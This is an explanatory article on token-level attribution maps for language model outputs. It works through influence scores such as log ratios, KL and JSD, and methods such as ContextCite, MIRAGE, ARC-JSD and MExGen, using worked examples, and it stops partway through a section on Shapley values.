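# Token-Level Attribution Maps of Language Model Outputs: What the Highlights Show About Evidence Use and Where They Mislead

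## What is a token-level attribution map, and what does a highlighted word stand for?

A token-level attribution map is a coloured copy of a text that a language model wrote or read. The shade of each word represents an influence score, an estimate of how much one piece of text changed the model's probability of producing another. Some maps highlight the words in the model's answer that depended on the documents in its input. Others highlight the passages in those documents that influenced a chosen part of the answer.

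A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a whole word or part of one. The word "Explanation", for example, may split into "Expl" and "anation" (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023). Each part gets its own attribution score, and *Inseq*, the paper's software library for computing these scores, can merge the two scores before it colours the word.

### How a model writes an answer

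A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, treat the $i$-th token of an answer as a random draw whose probabilities depend on three things:

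$$y_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid D,\; Q,\; y_{<i})$$

Here $D$ stands for the source documents, $Q$ for the question, and $y_{<i}$ for the prefix, the part of the answer already generated. So when the model generates the tenth word of a sentence, its input includes the nine words before it, and the tenth may depend more on them than on any document. Diffusion language models, which *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines, are one exception, because they generate text through a series of denoising steps.

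The source documents may come from the user, who might paste in a contract and ask about it, but often they come from a search system. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question in a collection and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. *RAGViz* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) traces the technique to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. It says RAG is useful because a model without documents has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its training, which is fixed and often leads to fabricated answers.

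Even when a model is given documents, its answer can come from the documents, from its parametric knowledge or from a mixture of the two, and the wording rarely shows which. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FootprintRAG*, interviewed eight researchers who regularly search the scientific literature. They found citations useful but insufficient, because a citation attached after the fact does not clearly show which evidence the system used.

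### The table behind the colours

An attribution map condenses a table of numbers. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) give the table one row for each answer token and one column for each earlier token in the documents, the question or the prefix. Each entry is the direct influence of the column's token on the row's token. A token cannot influence anything written before it, so the columns for the prefix are partly empty. Sarti and colleagues put the answer tokens in columns instead of rows, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the table to models that also take images as input.

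Suppose a shop's web page reads "Closed Mondays", and a model given this page answers a question about opening hours with "Shut on Mondays". If we treat each word as one token and leave out the question, there are three output tokens and four earlier ones, two from the source and two from the prefix. The numbers below are invented leave-one-out scores. Each is the amount by which the output token's probability falls when that earlier token is removed.

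| Output token | "Closed" (source) | "Mondays" (source) | "Shut" (prefix) | "on" (prefix) | Sum over source columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut" | 0.50 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.60 |
| "on" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.15 |
| "Mondays" | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

An output-side map uses one number per answer token, shown here in the last column. "Shut" and "Mondays" are dark, and "on" is pale. The real heat maps in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) show a similar pattern, in which words that merely link a sentence together rely more on earlier words of the same sentence, while content words also draw on distant context.

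A source-side map displays one row at a time, with a separate value for each source column. For the answer token "Mondays", it colours the source's "Mondays" at 0.65 and "Closed" only faintly. For "Shut", it colours "Closed" strongly and "Mondays" faintly. If the reader selects the phrase "on Mondays", the software adds the rows for the two words, which gives 0.10 for "Closed" and 0.75 for "Mondays". *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that works this way. When the user clicks a segment of the output, a heat map appears over all the text before it, including the prefix. *TokenShapley* (2025) covers the same task for each answer token, but only over the supplied context.

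Software could also show the whole table, but people find it hard to use. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), 18 computer science undergraduates tried an interactive heat map of input tokens against output tokens. They gave it a median ease-of-use rating of 3 out of 5, the lowest score in the study.

The simpler views leave out some influences. If the colouring stops at the source columns, neither view shows the 0.40 that "Shut" contributes to "on", even though "Shut" itself came largely from "Closed". The row sum can also mislead. If two retrieved pages both carry the notice, deleting either one changes nothing, so every source column is near zero, yet deleting both pages might change the answer completely. Some methods therefore skip the sum and compare the model's probabilities with and without all the documents. *Model Internals-based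 Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) does this first to find the answer tokens that depend on the documents, then traces each of those tokens to particular source words. In the paper's illustration, the answer word "smaller" is traced to "few" in the first document.

A published table from Sarti and colleagues shows how much a map can miss when it leaves out the prefix. A translation model turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which wrongly makes it *his* job. For the wrong word, "zijn", the English words score 0.44 in total and the Dutch prefix scores 0.37. Among the English words, "her" scores highest, at 0.21, while "teacher" scores 0.03. In the prefix, "leraar", the masculine noun the model had already written, scores 0.13. A map of the English sentence alone would highlight "her",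 the one word that contradicts the translation, and omit "leraar", which more plausibly caused the error.

### Influence, support and resemblance

A reader may take a highlight, such as the darkened "her", to mean that the marked text influenced the model, so that the output would have been less (or more) probable without it. Or the reader may take it to mean that the marked text supports a claim, that is, gives good reason to believe it, whatever happened inside the model. But the highlight may reflect only resemblance between two passages, which share words or have similar meanings.

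Researchers have used the word "attribution" for all of these. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) called the term overloaded in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* and proposed two terms to replace it. Contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced the model's output, and corroborative attribution identifies sources that support it. They conceived of contributive attribution mainly for training documents, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the idea to documents in the model's input.

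Resemblance is usually used to measure one of the other two. The simplest measure that Worledge and colleagues describe is an exact match, which equals 1 if the selected words of the answer occur verbatim in the source and 0 otherwise. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) test a subtler measure in *LAQuer*. It compares a model's internal representations of answer tokens and source tokens to find supporting passages. Qi and colleagues object to treating such results as evidence of influence, because a document can entail or closely resemble an answer without having affected it.

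An example from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, shows how influence, support and word matching differ. The model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and answers that it is Berlin. One retrieved document states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and a second praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model learned the answer in training and would give it just as confidently without either document, an influence map would be blank because neither document affected the answer. A support map would colour the first document, which states the answer, and a word-matching map would colour "Berlin" in both.

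A blank map surprises people because the sentence that proves the answer is not highlighted. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give an example from software documentation. A passage correctly explains that a command works in version 1.x of pandas, a data-analysis library. If the model already knows this, removing the passage hardly changes the output, so the passage gets a low score. They distinguish whether the *text* of a passage contributed from whether the *knowledge* in it did. Ablation, which removes or masks part of the input and measures the change in the output probabilities, tests only the contribution of the text. A low score can therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant or merely that it is redundant.

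A source can also influence a statement without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a fact in a document and writes something false. Nothing in the document supports the statement, but the misread fact led to it, so anyone trying to correct the error would want to find that fact. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if it points to a retrieved document that both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

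### Faithfulness and plausibility

"Faithful" has a related meaning when it describes a map. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most, which can be tested by erasing the dark tokens and seeing whether the output changes. An attribution map is therefore faithful to the degree that its colours reflect what changed the model's output, rather than what looks reasonable to a reader.

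Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever the model is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject using human judges to assess faithfulness, arguing that people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

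Plausibility does require human judgement. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports that researchers often measure it by how closely a model's highlights resemble those that human annotators drew. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison and notes that implausible highlights tend to accompany biased predictions or failures to generalise. An odd-looking map can therefore be useful, because a faithful map has to look odd if the model relied on an irrelevant word.

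Jacovi and Goldberg argued for judging faithfulness by degree, because every explanation simplifies and they expected no method to be perfectly faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and this graded view. Work on retrieval uses the terms less consistently. Wallat and colleagues point out that "answer faithfulness" there often refers to support, meaning that the cited document supports the statement.

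### Who uses the maps

Readers use highlights to check an answer. Hirsch and colleagues imagine someone who reads a long answer about labelling genetically modified food, selects the words "They deserve to know what they are eating", and wants to see only the source passages that bear on that claim. This reader needs passages that support the claim, but highlights showing which passages influenced the model would look much the same on screen.

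Developers use the maps to find faults. When Wang and colleagues asked their system "What is HTML?", the answer included too much about the syntax of tags. The map highlighted a retrieved page about tags, and removing that page made the answer more focused. Their colours show attention, an internal weighting that is only a rough guide to influence. Tenney and colleagues describe a menu assistant that recommends quiche to a customer who cannot eat eggs. Using the heat map, the developer finds a worked example in the instructions that, because of a copying error, recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions. Tenney and colleagues concede that most methods of this type do not causally predict a model's behaviour, but defend them as useful hints about where to look. Researchers who study reasoning, such as Walker and Ewetz, care most about the prefix columns, which relate a model's later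 steps to its earlier ones.

Researchers were colouring text by what a model computes before large language models existed. Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016), in *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, coloured presidential speeches by topic, and credited Karpathy and colleagues with a similar display of a neural network's internal states in 2015. They also used colour to examine a language-identification program that had labelled 17% of a set of American tweets as non-English, nearly all of them wrongly. The colours showed that the ending of "lmao" was pushing the program towards Portuguese. The program classified each message by adding up a fixed weight for each short run of letters, and each letter's colour showed the sum of the weights for all the runs that included it. A large language model computes no such sum over its input tokens, so anyone who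 wants to colour its answers has to estimate how much each token mattered.

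## How is an answer token scored for its dependence on the source documents?

The most direct estimate comes from giving the model the same answer twice, once with the source documents in its input and once without them. Suppose a visitor pastes in a museum's leaflet and asks when the museum opened, and the model answers "The museum opened in 1987". To score "1987", software gives the model the leaflet, the question and the prefix "The museum opened in", and records the probability of "1987" as the next token. Then it deletes the leaflet, leaves the question and the prefix as they were, and records the probability again. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

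$$s_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid D,\; Q,\; y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid Q,\; y_{<i})}$$

If "1987" has a probability of 0.92 with the leaflet and 0.04 without it, the ratio is 23 and the score is its natural logarithm, 3.14 nats. The probabilities for "opened" are 0.60 and 0.55, so its score is only 0.09. An output-side map would show "1987" dark and "opened" almost white. That seems right, since the question already mentions opening and only the leaflet gives the year.

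The prefix has to stay fixed because a model without the leaflet might write a different answer, with no "1987" in it to compare. In a translation example from Sarti and colleagues, a model given the preceding sentence translates a question about some women as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", but without that sentence it writes "Ils sont à l'hôtel?". The pronoun changes both gender and position. The software therefore feeds the first version to the model in both conditions and records the probability of each token. Because the answer already exists, one pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens, so two passes score the whole answer.

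The drawback is that the prefix may already contain information the documents supplied. If the tokeniser splits the year into "198" and "7", the second piece can score low because the first is already in the prefix. Words that an answer repeats can score low for the same reason.

### Negative scores

Suppose the leaflet always calls the building "the gallery". Including the leaflet lowers the probability of "museum" from 0.90 to 0.45 and raises that of "gallery" from 0.02 to 0.40. "Museum" is still the most likely word, so the model writes it, and its score is the natural logarithm of 0.45/0.90, or −0.69. A negative score means that the documents made a word less probable and the model wrote it anyway. Here the difference is a harmless choice of wording, but the same score on a date or a name could mean that the model relied on its parametric knowledge instead of the document.

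A map in shades of one colour can't show whether retrieved text raised or lowered a word's probability. *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling* (Li, Guo and Kumar, 2022) uses green where the text raised it and red where the text lowered it. Sarti and colleagues print the log ratio with a minus sign, so anyone who copies their formula should check which sign means the text raised the probability.

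The log ratios of the tokens in an answer can be summed. If the leaflet doesn't change the probabilities of the other words, the scores of "museum", "opened" and "1987" sum to about 2.5, so the leaflet made the whole sentence about 12.5 times more probable. Li, Guo and Kumar used this kind of sum to define how useful a retrieved passage was.

A ratio can also exaggerate the effect on a word that remains very unlikely. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 4.6, more than the year does, while the difference between the probabilities is only 0.0099 for that word and 0.88 for the year. Another variant, the likelihood ratio, divides the probability with the documents by the sum of both probabilities. It gives 0.96 for "1987", 0.52 for "opened" and 0.33 for "museum", with 0.5 meaning no effect. This scale is easier to read, but it ranks the tokens in the same order as the log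 ratio.

### Which kinds of word gain most

Li, Guo and Kumar also broke their differences down by part of speech. They compared two models of the same size that predicted web text, one with the help of a related passage retrieved from a large collection and one without. They sorted the predicted words by whether each word appeared in the retrieved passage and whether it had already appeared in the preceding text. The table gives the percentage improvement in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct word.

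| Part of speech | In the passage only | In the passage and the preceding text | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns | 35.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Numbers | 20.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Common nouns | 16.2 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Adjectives | 13.1 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Verbs (base form) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Determiners | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Prepositions | 3.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Names gained most, followed by numbers and nouns, and the gain nearly disappeared when the word was not in the passage. A name that had appeared earlier in the text gained far less, presumably because the model could copy it from there. Grammatical words gained little because they can usually be predicted from the words next to them. If a model uses its documents, its map should therefore show names and dates as dark and prepositions as pale.

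Li, Guo and Kumar trained the two models separately, so these figures are not quite the score defined above. A model trained with passages always available may memorise fewer facts, which would widen the gap. Later methods avoid this problem by running a single model in both conditions.

### Comparing whole distributions

The log ratio uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, but the documents may also change the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose that after "The museum opened", the word "in" has a probability of 0.50 with or without the leaflet. With the leaflet, "to" (as in "to the public") rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and "its" (as in "its doors") falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The log ratio for "in" is zero, even though the leaflet changed the model's predictions for the next word.

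Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks this up. It computes the log ratio for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and averages them, weighting each by its probability with the documents:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution with the documents and $P'$ the distribution without them. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) instead compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P')$, and averages the two results:

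$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

The next table shows all three scores for the museum sentence, in nats, with all words not yet mentioned grouped as a single alternative.

| Token | With leaflet | Without leaflet | Log ratio | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "museum" | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.69 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| "opened" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
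| "in" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| "1987" | 0.92 | 0.04 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 0.47 |

Neither divergence can be negative, so neither shows whether the leaflet raised or lowered a token's probability, and "museum" now looks as if the leaflet supported it. The word "in" is coloured because the probabilities of "to" and "its" changed, so its colour doesn't show that the leaflet made the model write "in".

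Unlike KL, JSD has a ceiling, which is 0.69 nats, or one bit. If the probability of "1987" without the leaflet were 0.0001 instead of 0.04, its log ratio would rise from 3.14 to 9.13, but its JSD would rise only from 0.47 to 0.55. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prefer JSD in *Attributing Response to Context* because KL becomes very large when a token is likely with the documents but has almost no probability without them. The ceiling makes scores easier to compare, but it also shrinks the difference between a surprising word and an extremely surprising one.

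### Finding the dependent words, then their sources

Sarti and colleagues tested several of these scores on translation, in a framework called PECoRe. They further trained three English–French models to use up to four preceding sentences. The test set was 250 translations of film dialogue and 400 made-up examples, in which annotators had marked the French words that could only be chosen correctly using the earlier sentences. PECoRe scores every word of a translation and flags those whose scores are more than one standard deviation above the average for that example.

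The log ratio and the likelihood ratio agreed well with the annotators on translations that needed the context, and less well on the full test sets, partly because models often choose the right word without the context. KL did as well or better, so the shifts among unchosen words seem to carry information. The larger of two related models chose the right word in 83% of the film examples, but only 58% were cases where it needed the context. In the other correct examples, a habit such as defaulting to masculine pronouns gave the right answer. A low score on those words is accurate, even though an annotator would mark them. Conversely, some apparent false alarms were words that did depend on context, but in a way the annotators had not been looking for.

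After PECoRe flags a word, it finds the word the model would have written at the same point without the context. It then measures which context tokens favoured the actual word over that alternative, using gradients, one of several techniques for locating source words that the next section explains. Two translations from Wikipedia show that a word can depend heavily on the context and still be wrong. In one, a model turned a rugby score of "26-00" into "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the previous sentence. In the other, a model translated a reference to the king and Madam Elizabeth as "elles", the feminine "they", and PECoRe traced the pronoun to the "mob of market women" that had surrounded them.

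In MIRAGE, Qi and colleagues applied the procedure to retrieved documents. MIRAGE scores each answer token by KL, applies the same cut-off, traces the flagged tokens to the documents and merges the results into a citation for each sentence. On 1,144 short answers in five languages, its citations agreed with human annotators in 83.4% of cases. Tuning the cut-off on 142 annotated examples raised agreement to 86.7%. A separate 11-billion-parameter model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, reached 84.2% when everything was machine-translated into English, but only 68.0% without translation.

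Longer answers were harder to attribute. Qi and colleagues took answers to questions from an "explain like I'm five" forum and used the entailment model to compare MIRAGE's citations with those the models had written themselves. For Zephyr, MIRAGE raised the F1 score, which balances missed citations against wrong ones, from 30.6 to 45.6. For Llama 2, it raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.6, and the share of citations that were correct fell from 37.9% to 26.2%.

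All of these figures measure agreement about whether a document supports the answer, which is what the annotators and the entailment model judged. MIRAGE instead measures whether the document influenced the answer. The two can differ, as in one example from the forum questions. The model wrote that a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and a retrieved document explained that the code stops the siren once it has gone off. The model cited that document and the entailment model judged that it supported the claim, but MIRAGE found no token in the sentence that depended on it. Qi and colleagues count this as a success, since the document does not support the claim. However, a low score shows only that the model would probably have written those words without the document, as with the capital of Germany.

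A cut-off set at the average KL score plus one standard deviation only compares words within the same answer. In the museum sentence, this cut-off is about 2.0, so only "1987" passes. If every score were a hundred times smaller, "1987" would still pass, because the cut-off would shrink by the same factor. The rule may therefore flag a word in an answer that hardly used the documents, and it may miss a moderately dependent word in an answer that used them throughout.

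### Removing one sentence at a time

Deleting all the documents shows that a token depended on something in them. Li and colleagues remove a single sentence at a time instead. Their method, ARC-JSD, keeps the answer fixed, deletes sentence $c_k$ from the documents $D$, computes the JSD at each answer token and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(c_k) = \sum_i \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\cdot \mid D, Q, y_{<i}),\; p(\cdot \mid D \setminus c_k, Q, y_{<i})\big)$$

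The sentence with the largest total is the attributed source. Before they are added, the separate terms form an output-side map for that sentence. When a model answered that a mosquito has two wings, the decisive source sentence mentioned "a pair of wings", and removing it affected the token "two" most. In an answer naming Amos and Wilfrid Ayre as the founders of a shipyard, the highest scores fell on "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re". The endings of the two first names are not among them, which fits the earlier point about prefixes, since after "Am" and "Wil" the model can finish each name with little help from the document.

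Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three sets of questions whose answers came with a labelled source sentence. The documents averaged 5 sentences in the easiest set and 94 in the hardest, MuSiQue, where an answer requires several facts. Across four models, ARC-JSD picked the labelled sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods, including MIRAGE, and ran up to three times faster. It needs one run for each sentence plus one for the full text, so longer documents take more computation. ContextCite estimates the same effects from a fixed number of random deletions. At its setting of 32 runs, it needs fewer runs than ARC-JSD when there are more than 32 sentences, but it was less accurate. JSD also balanced accuracy and computation better than KL and three other measures of distance, but that comparison covered only the ranking of source sentences, not which measure gives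 the better map of answer tokens.

When every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, roughly the level of noise, Li and colleagues propose labeling the answer "low-evidence" and naming no source. This fixed cut-off avoids the problem that a relative ranking always has a top source. They take the label to mean that the answer came from parametric knowledge or that the retrieved passages were irrelevant. But an answer that rests entirely on the documents can also get the label if two sentences state the same fact, like the two web pages with the same notice, because deleting either one leaves the other. Deleting all the documents at once would catch this, so the two comparisons work best together. The totals also grow with the number of answer tokens, which makes a single threshold stricter for short answers than for long ones.

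### Splitting the credit between source and prefix

Some methods calculate the score from the model's internal computation, without deleting any text. They go back to research on machine translation, where deleting the source sentence maklittle sense because it leaves the model nothing to translate. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) examined the relative contributions of the source sentence and the prefix (the words already generated) to the prediction of each translated word.

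They adapted a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for its preferred next token and passes that amount backwards through the network. Each unit hands its portion to the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed. A unit holding 0.6 that received two thirds of its input from one neighbour passes 0.4 back to that neighbour. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the amounts that arrive at the input tokens add up to the original score, which one can set to 1:

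$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

In 1,000 English–French sentence pairs, the source's share fell over the course of the translation, with a sharp drop at the end-of-sentence token. When Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share fell at every later position, even if the replacement was only one token long. They connect this with a known failure in which a translation model produces fluent text largely unrelated to the source. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) later applied the same measure to models that learn without paired translations.

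Unlike a log ratio, a share divides up the credit for a prediction, so a word can get 70% of its score from the source even if the model would have chosen the same word without it. Sarti and colleagues tested a gradient-based share and found that it was a poor guide to which words change when the context is removed. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because including negative ones gave heat maps that looked unreasonable to them, so their shares cannot be negative like the score of "museum".

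### Seven sources for each probability

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each answer token into seven parts and uses them to detect hallucinations, defined as content inconsistent with the retrieved documents. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, builds its prediction in a list of numbers, and each layer adds to their values. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens. Feed-forward blocks work only on the current position, and researchers associate them with knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

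TPA converts the running list into a provisional next-token probability before and after each block, and credits the block with the difference. If the probability of "1987" is 0.10 before an attention block and 0.25 after it, the block is credited with 0.15. TPA then divides the attention credit into four parts, for the question, the documents, the earlier answer tokens and the latest token, largely according to attention weights. The other three parts are for the feed-forward blocks, the starting representation of the latest token and a final rescaling step. The seven parts add up exactly to the token's probability.

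That exactness guarantees little about the individual parts, because any series of before-and-after differences adds up to its final value, whatever the steps in between mean. The division of credit within attention is also only as good as the attention weights it is based on. Lu and colleagues average the contributions for each part of speech and train a classifier on the resulting 126 numbers, rather than colouring answers by the contributions directly. They separate parts of speech because heavy reliance on feed-forward blocks is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name.

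On RAGTruth, a collection of answers labelled for hallucination, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.87 for Mistral-7B, against 0.80 for the best competitor, and 0.60 against 0.55 for the newer Qwen3-8B. On a smaller collection, it trailed an older method for one of three models. Low credit to the documents on nouns was associated with hallucination in several models, which fits the part-of-speech findings of 2022. Other signals differed between models. High credit to the final rescaling step on numbers was associated with hallucination in Llama2-7B but with factual answers in the larger Llama2-13B, so no fixed colour scale for these parts would work across models. The extraction takes about 20 seconds per answer and requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed commercial systems.

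### Groundedness scores for clinical summaries

*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses attention alone to find unsupported sentences in summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. For each summary token, the method averages the attention weights over all layers, adds them up within each source sentence and keeps the largest total. Each summary sentence is then scored for groundedness from its tokens' totals, for example by averaging them. A low score means the attention was spread thinly over the source. The method needs no second run because the model computes attention anyway.

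How well this works depends on the model. For the medically trained HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, the score had an AUROC of 0.767. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.586, and a simple comparison of sentence meanings did better, at 0.697. Withholding the least grounded fifth of the medical model's sentences raised the proportion of supported ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. A language model supplied the labels for all of these tests, and Yan and colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand.

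Attention is only correlational evidence of where a statement came from. The attention-based score also measures how concentrated the attention is, so a summary sentence that correctly combines three remarks from different parts of a conversation could score low simply because its attention is spread out.

### Reading scores from document labels

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) presents LoDIT, a system that scores each document separately while the model is writing. LoDIT places a label such as "AA" or "BB" before and after each document. At every step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, including the labels. When the model writes "rib" in an answer about steak, LoDIT treats the logit of "AA" at that step as document AA's contribution to "rib". The labels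 rank too low to appear in the answer. LoDIT cites a document for a sentence if the document's label scores above 3 on more than three quarters of the sentence's tokens.

Raw logits reflect how common a label is and where its document appears in the input, so Albarede and colleagues train the model toward target logits, including 4 for a document that the reference answer cites and 2 for one that is present but uncited. On three sets of questions, LoDIT scored 70.9, 47.6 and 48.9 on a measure that combines correct answers, justified refusals and supported citations, while MIRAGE scored 59.0, 29.5 and 41.6. Without this training, LoDIT's scores fell to 55.1, 25.1 and 30.0. LoDIT took about 0.4 seconds per question on the first set, roughly half the time of a version that compared the label scores with and without the text.

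Albarede and colleagues describe the label scores as capturing causal influence, but the training targets for those scores come from reference citations, which identify the documents that support a statement. A model could learn to raise the label of the document that ought to be cited, whether or not that document affected the word it is writing. LoDIT's high scores show that it cites well, but showing influence would also require removing the cited document and checking whether the probability of the word falls.

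## How is the influence traced to particular words in the source?

Once an output-side map has shown that "1987" depended on the museum's leaflet, a reader may want to know which words of the leaflet supplied the year. The most literal way to find out is to delete one piece of the leaflet at a time. If $Y$ is the chosen part of the answer and $s_k$ is one sentence or word of the source, the leave-one-out score is

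$$\tau_k = \log p(Y \mid D,\; Q) - \log p(Y \mid D \setminus s_k,\; Q)$$

with the prefix held fixed as before. If only one sentence gives the year, deleting it lowers the probability of "1987" from 0.92 to 0.04. That sentence scores 3.14, as much as the whole leaflet did, and the others score close to zero.

Scoring every word of a 1,000-word document this way takes 1,001 runs of the model. Trinh and colleagues mention two shortcuts. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation, and TracLLM combines such scores with a guided search through long inputs.

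Removing a single word can also break the sentence around it. Without its year, "The gallery opened in 1987 in a former mill" becomes "The gallery opened in in a former mill", and the model may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing fact. Software can instead replace the word with a neutral marker or block the model's attention to it, but the scores differ somewhat depending on the method. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) reports the same difficulty when silence replaces a sound, and adds that a removal score mixes the direct contribution of the evidence with the model's compensation for losing it.

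### ContextCite: random deletions and a fitted line

ContextCite repeatedly deletes about half of the source at random. In each run, it keeps ($v_k = 1$) or deletes ($v_k = 0$) each sentence $k$ independently with equal probability. It then gives the model the remaining text and records the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer.

Next it converts each probability to a logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of sentence effects can fall outside that range, and so can a logit. A probability of 0.92 becomes 2.44, and 0.04 becomes −3.18.

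Finally it fits a linear model with one weight for each sentence, choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \operatorname{logit} f(v_i) - b - \sum_k w_k v_{ik} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|$$

The first term measures how badly the weights predict the $n$ recorded results. The second, the LASSO penalty, pushes the weights toward zero and sets most of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores. In the museum example, the sentence with the year would get a weight of about 5.6, the difference between the two logits, before the penalty shrinks it a little.

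The penalty allows ContextCite to work with fewer runs than sentences. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence article about Antarctica. Only two of the sentences mattered, and the recorded probabilities fell into four clusters according to which of the two were present. The effect of removing both nearly equaled the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such sparseness is common, with few sentences changing the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more.

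Both properties are assumptions, though. If an answer requires facts from two sentences and neither helps alone, a linear model will split the joint effect between them and mispredict what happens when only one is present. The method also fits poorly when an answer draws a little on every paragraph, because it pushes most weights to zero.

### From sentences down to words

MExGen, described in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), scores individual words without testing every word in the source. It first scores whole sentences, then splits the few most important ones into phrases or words and scores again. Suppose a document has 50 sentences of 20 words each. If the top three sentences are split into words, the first round takes 50 deletions and the second takes 107 (47 sentences and 60 words), compared with 1,000 for testing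 every word. The saving comes from skipping the words in low-scoring sentences, so those words never get scores of their own.

Leave-one-out is one of three scoring methods that MExGen can use. Another, C-LIME, fits a linear model much as ContextCite does, but removes only a few pieces at a time so that the text stays close to the original. In one news summary, C-LIME traced the word "motorway" to the article's mention of "M54", a British road.

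MExGen can also work with models that return only text. After each deletion, the model writes a new answer, and a separate program measures how similar it is to the original, for example by comparing numerical representations of their meanings. A piece scores highly if removing it makes the new answer much less similar. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity measures gave attributions close to those from log probabilities. However, they are less sensitive to effects on a single token. If a deletion lowers the probability of "1987" from 0.92 to 0.55 and the software always picks the most likely token, the text stays the same and the deletion appears to have no effect.

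### Sharing the credit: the Shapley value

MExGen's third scoring method, L-SHAP, approximates the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine adding the pieces of the source to an empty input in random order and noting how much each one raises the probability of the answer when it arrives. A piece's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ as the result obtained from a subset $S$ of the $N$ pieces, the value of piece $z$ is

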